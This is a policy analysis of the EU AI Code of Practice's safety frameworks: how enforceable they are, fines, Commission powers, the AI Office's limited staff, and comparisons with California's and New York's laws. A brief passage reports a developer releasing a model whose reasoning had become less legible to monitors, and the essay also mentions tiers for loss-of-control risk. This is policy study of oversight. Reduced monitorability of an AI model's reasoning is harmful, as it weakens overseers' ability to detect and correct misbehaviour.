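Under Measure 1.2, a Signatory undertakes to carry out the processes and measures in its Framework, so a departure from the Framework normally breaks a commitment under the Code. But the Commission can fine a provider only for infringing the Act or obstructing its enforcement, and the Code isn't part of the Act. To fine a Signatory for a departure, the Commission would have to show that it also put the company in breach of Article 55.

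The lapses of the invented company that makes Larch illustrate the difference. If later tests checked the same things as the one its engineers skipped during training, the company probably still met its duty to evaluate the model. But Larch was on sale for nine days without identity checks, so the company left unmitigated a risk that it had itself classed as needing them. That looks much more like an infringement of Article 55.

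The Framework can also be stricter than the law. If a company promises to test a model every two weeks during training but tests it every three, it has broken its Framework, though a three-week interval may be perfectly adequate under the Act. This gives companies some reason to promise less, since a modest Framework is easier to follow. The state-of-the-art requirement and the yearly assessment, in which a company must list and explain its lapses, both work against that incentive. The drafters evidently expected lapses and wanted companies to record them.

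A written Framework also makes fault easier to prove. The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted "intentionally or negligently", and a provider that described a safeguard as necessary can't easily claim it didn't know the safeguard was needed. Latham & Watkins notes that people may sue for damages under other laws, though the Act itself creates no such claim, and that documentation kept under the Code may help the provider defend itself. That documentation would help the claimant instead if the provider ignored what it wrote.

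Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can also make voluntary commitments binding by decision if a provider offers them during a dialogue with it. For instance, if a company offered to add a tier for harmful manipulation by a certain date and the Commission made that commitment binding, the company could no longer treat the date as only a target.

### Fines, interim measures and information requests

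The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million limit applies to providers with turnover below €500 million. A company with €200 million in turnover could owe €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, and one with €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. Latham & Watkins reads the last factor as a possible reason to reduce a fine. But the wording doesn't specify whether commitments should raise or lower a fine, so a Signatory that deliberately broke its commitments would arguably gain nothing from having made them.

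The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. A company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start only when it stops, so a company that infringed the Act by having no manipulation tier couldn't let the period run out while it still had none. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

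Two other powers could matter more to a large developer than the fine:

- **Interim measures.** Even before it opens proceedings, the Commission can stop a company from making a model available on the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that an infringement appears likely at first examination, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act.
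- **Model access.** For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access as deep as the company's own employees have, including to the weights and source code. It can also require the company to switch off logging, so that the company can't watch what the evaluators do.

The AI Office has so far used a milder power, the request for information. At least some of the first requests must have gone out by 26 August 2026, when Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The companies that received the requests about training data had neither published the required summaries nor taken part in informal dialogues with the AI Office, so cooperation evidently still matters. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any provider yet.

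A Signatory sends its Framework to the AI Office under Measure 1.4 because it promised to. If the AI Office formally requests the same document under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can fine the company for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if its safeguards were adequate.

### The duties sorted

The table compares the Code with the company policies in force when the Commission published it in July 2025: Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0.

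| Duty | Status for the three companies | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Having a written Framework | Already practised by all three | Its length and format, and whether to merge it with a voluntary policy |
| General description of risk processes | Already practised by all three | How much detail to give |
| Trigger points, with reasons (point 1) | Already practised by some; only Anthropic had fixed ones | When the tests happen and how light they are |
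| Tiers for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control (point 2(a)) | Already practised by some, with gaps | The capability at which each tier begins |
| Tiers for harmful manipulation (point 2(a)) | New for all three, though OpenAI had tracked persuasion until April 2025 | The capability at which each tier begins |
| How much risk is acceptable (point 2(a)) | Left to the company, which must give reasons | The limit itself |
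| Mitigations for each tier (point 2(b)) | Already practised by some | Which safeguards to use |
| Timeline estimates (point 2(c)) | New for all three | The method, and whether to give a range or probabilities |
| Statement on outside influence (point 2(d)) | New for all three | Whether outsiders have any influence |
| Allocation of responsibility (point 3) | Already practised by some, in part | Who holds each responsibility |
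| Update process (point 4) | Already practised by some | Whose approval a new version needs |
| Deadlines for confirming the Framework | New for all three | Only the release date, which can bring the deadline forward |
| Unredacted access for the AI Office | New for all three | Nothing |
| Yearly Framework assessment | Already practised by some; Anthropic commissioned outside reviews of adherence | Who carries it out |
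| Public summary | Left largely to the company; all three already published their whole policies | How much to publish, and when |

Five duties are new for all three companies. Four of them mainly require the companies to give the AI Office information or set dates. Only the manipulation tiers add a new limit on the models themselves. Judging by the new duties alone, the Code may seem to have changed little about how these companies treat dangerous models.

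The Code's main effect is on duties the companies had already taken on. It may matter less for raising their standards than for making those standards harder to lower. Under a voluntary policy, a company can drop a rule whenever it likes. Anthropic dropped its testing schedule, and Google replaced a measurable cyber threshold with a vaguer one. A Signatory that made either change to its Framework would have to explain it in a changelog, send the new version to the AI Office and be ready to defend it as state of the art.

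### How much room the wording leaves

The company's choices in the last column depend on the expressions "appropriate", "state-of-the-art", "high-level" and "if and insofar as necessary". The glossary defines only the first two.

The word "appropriate" applies to the trigger points, the tiers, the safety margin, the safeguards and the yearly assessment. Samwald and colleagues apply the same test, "suitable and necessary", whether a company uses best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is what the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best approach at the time, so these companies have some influence over their own standard. If five out of six developers tested their models at each fourfold increase in training compute, that schedule could count as best practice, but it would still be inappropriate if the gaps between tests were too long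 to catch a model crossing a tier. A company can also use the word "necessary" to reject a stricter measure, by arguing that the purpose doesn't require it.

"State of the art" leaves providers less room. Because it lies beyond best practice, companies can't lower it by agreeing among themselves. It applies to the Framework as a whole, and also to model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates. Oddly, this means that a state-of-the-art document consists partly of tiers and trigger points that need only be appropriate. In the recitals, though, Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A quick benchmark might rule out cyber risk for a model that fails every basic hacking task, but it would hardly do so for a flagship model that already completes some of the harder ones.

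A company may also depart from the usual methods if it can show that its own are at least as safe and more efficient. Under Measure 10.1, a Signatory that relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or innovation to comply with the Code must keep track of its justification and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can therefore ask for reasons that the Framework needn't include, such as why the company chose one safeguard over another.

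A company must give a "high-level" description of its processes and of the mitigations at each tier, but the term is undefined. A company could seemingly write "strong access controls apply at tier 2". It could also write that only vetted security organisations will get access and that the weights will be protected against state attackers. Both descriptions are high-level, but only the second lets the AI Office check whether the company did what it planned. Two recitals support the second. One makes the level of detail in documentation proportionate to the risk, so a developer whose model can attack well-defended systems must provide more detail than one whose model barely exceeds the compute threshold. The other requires an interpretation that serves the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk.

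The Code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary." Even when a company must publish one, it makes the first decision on how much to disclose, and the Code gives readers no way to demand more.

The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, while the Code uses "e.g." for examples. The four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 follow the word "includes", so they are compulsory. A company can define its trigger points by something other than time or training compute, because those follow "e.g."

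The AI Office can narrow much of providers' discretion through guidance, without amending the Code. It would be harder to use guidance to create a duty with no basis in the text, such as a compulsory outside veto on releases.

### Who decides what is safe

A company still sets its own limit on acceptable risk, as critics can fairly point out. The usual reply is that a Signatory has to justify that limit to a regulator that can fine it. Martino Lena accepts that the Code requires reasons for the risk tiers, but objects that companies keep discretion over which reasons are adequate and how fully to explain them.

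She gives three examples of companies' discretion, and the Code deals with them unequally well.

The first concerns OpenAI's tests of what GPT-6 Astra can do. When the model refused a task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This scoring rule risks overstating the model's abilities in order to avoid missing one. Martino Lena considers the rule defensible but says nothing compels OpenAI to identify it as a choice. The Code comes close to compelling Signatories to do so, because their Model Reports must describe how they scored each relevant evaluation. The AI Office would see the rule and could ask what the results would be without it.

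In the second example, OpenAI found that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it wouldn't accept a further loss of monitorability. The AI Office would learn of such a change because the Code lists reasoning that is less legible to people among its examples of information for the Model Report. The company must also justify in detail why it accepts the risk. But the Code doesn't specify how much monitorability a developer may give up, so the AI Office would have to judge OpenAI's argument without a standard. Martino Lena's criticism is strongest here. As she argues, better science can improve the measurement, but it can't settle how much risk is acceptable.

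The third example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, a few days before Amodei committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. The Code requires independent external evaluation, with exceptions, and companies must explain which evaluator they chose or why they had none. It gives no particular institute a right of access, and Anthropic would not necessarily have to explain why it turned one away.

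The duty to justify goes further than the criticism suggests, at least for Signatories, but its value depends on how well the regulator can judge the answers. Unlike outside critics, the AI Office can read all the Frameworks side by side. If five companies set their first cyber tier at roughly the same level and a sixth sets it much higher, the sixth will have to explain the difference. This comparison doesn't need an official limit on risk, but it fails if all six are too lenient. Martino Lena's proposed taxonomy would make such comparisons easier by requiring companies to report the same decisions under the same headings.

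The AI Office's capacity to check the Frameworks is a more serious doubt. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The 40 and the 160 may not cover the same work, so they don't show a fourfold shortfall. Forty people can read the half-dozen or so Frameworks that the Code probably produces, but testing the claims in them is much harder, because it means repeating evaluations on several companies' newest models while those companies keep releasing more.

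A fixed legal limit would give the AI Office a firmer basis, but a limit such as a maximum score on a hacking benchmark could become meaningless within months as models improved and testers found better tools. Martino Lena herself thinks it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards. The sensible criticism of the Code is therefore that the Commission hasn't yet shown publicly what it does when a company proposes a bad limit, rather than that companies propose the limits at all.

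### California and New York

Two American states also require frameworks, but they rely more on publication than the EU does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The company decides how to set its thresholds and what to do when a model crosses them, and the law has no equivalent of Measure 4.2, which forbids a Signatory to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable. SB 53 is stricter than the EU rules in one respect, because a company that fails to follow its own framework automatically breaks the law. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a small fraction of what the Commission could impose on a large developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days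 in most cases in California. A company subject to all three laws could write one document, as OpenAI has done for California and the EU. It would have to publish the document to comply with the state laws and include the parts that only the EU requires, such as timeline estimates and a tier for harmful manipulation.
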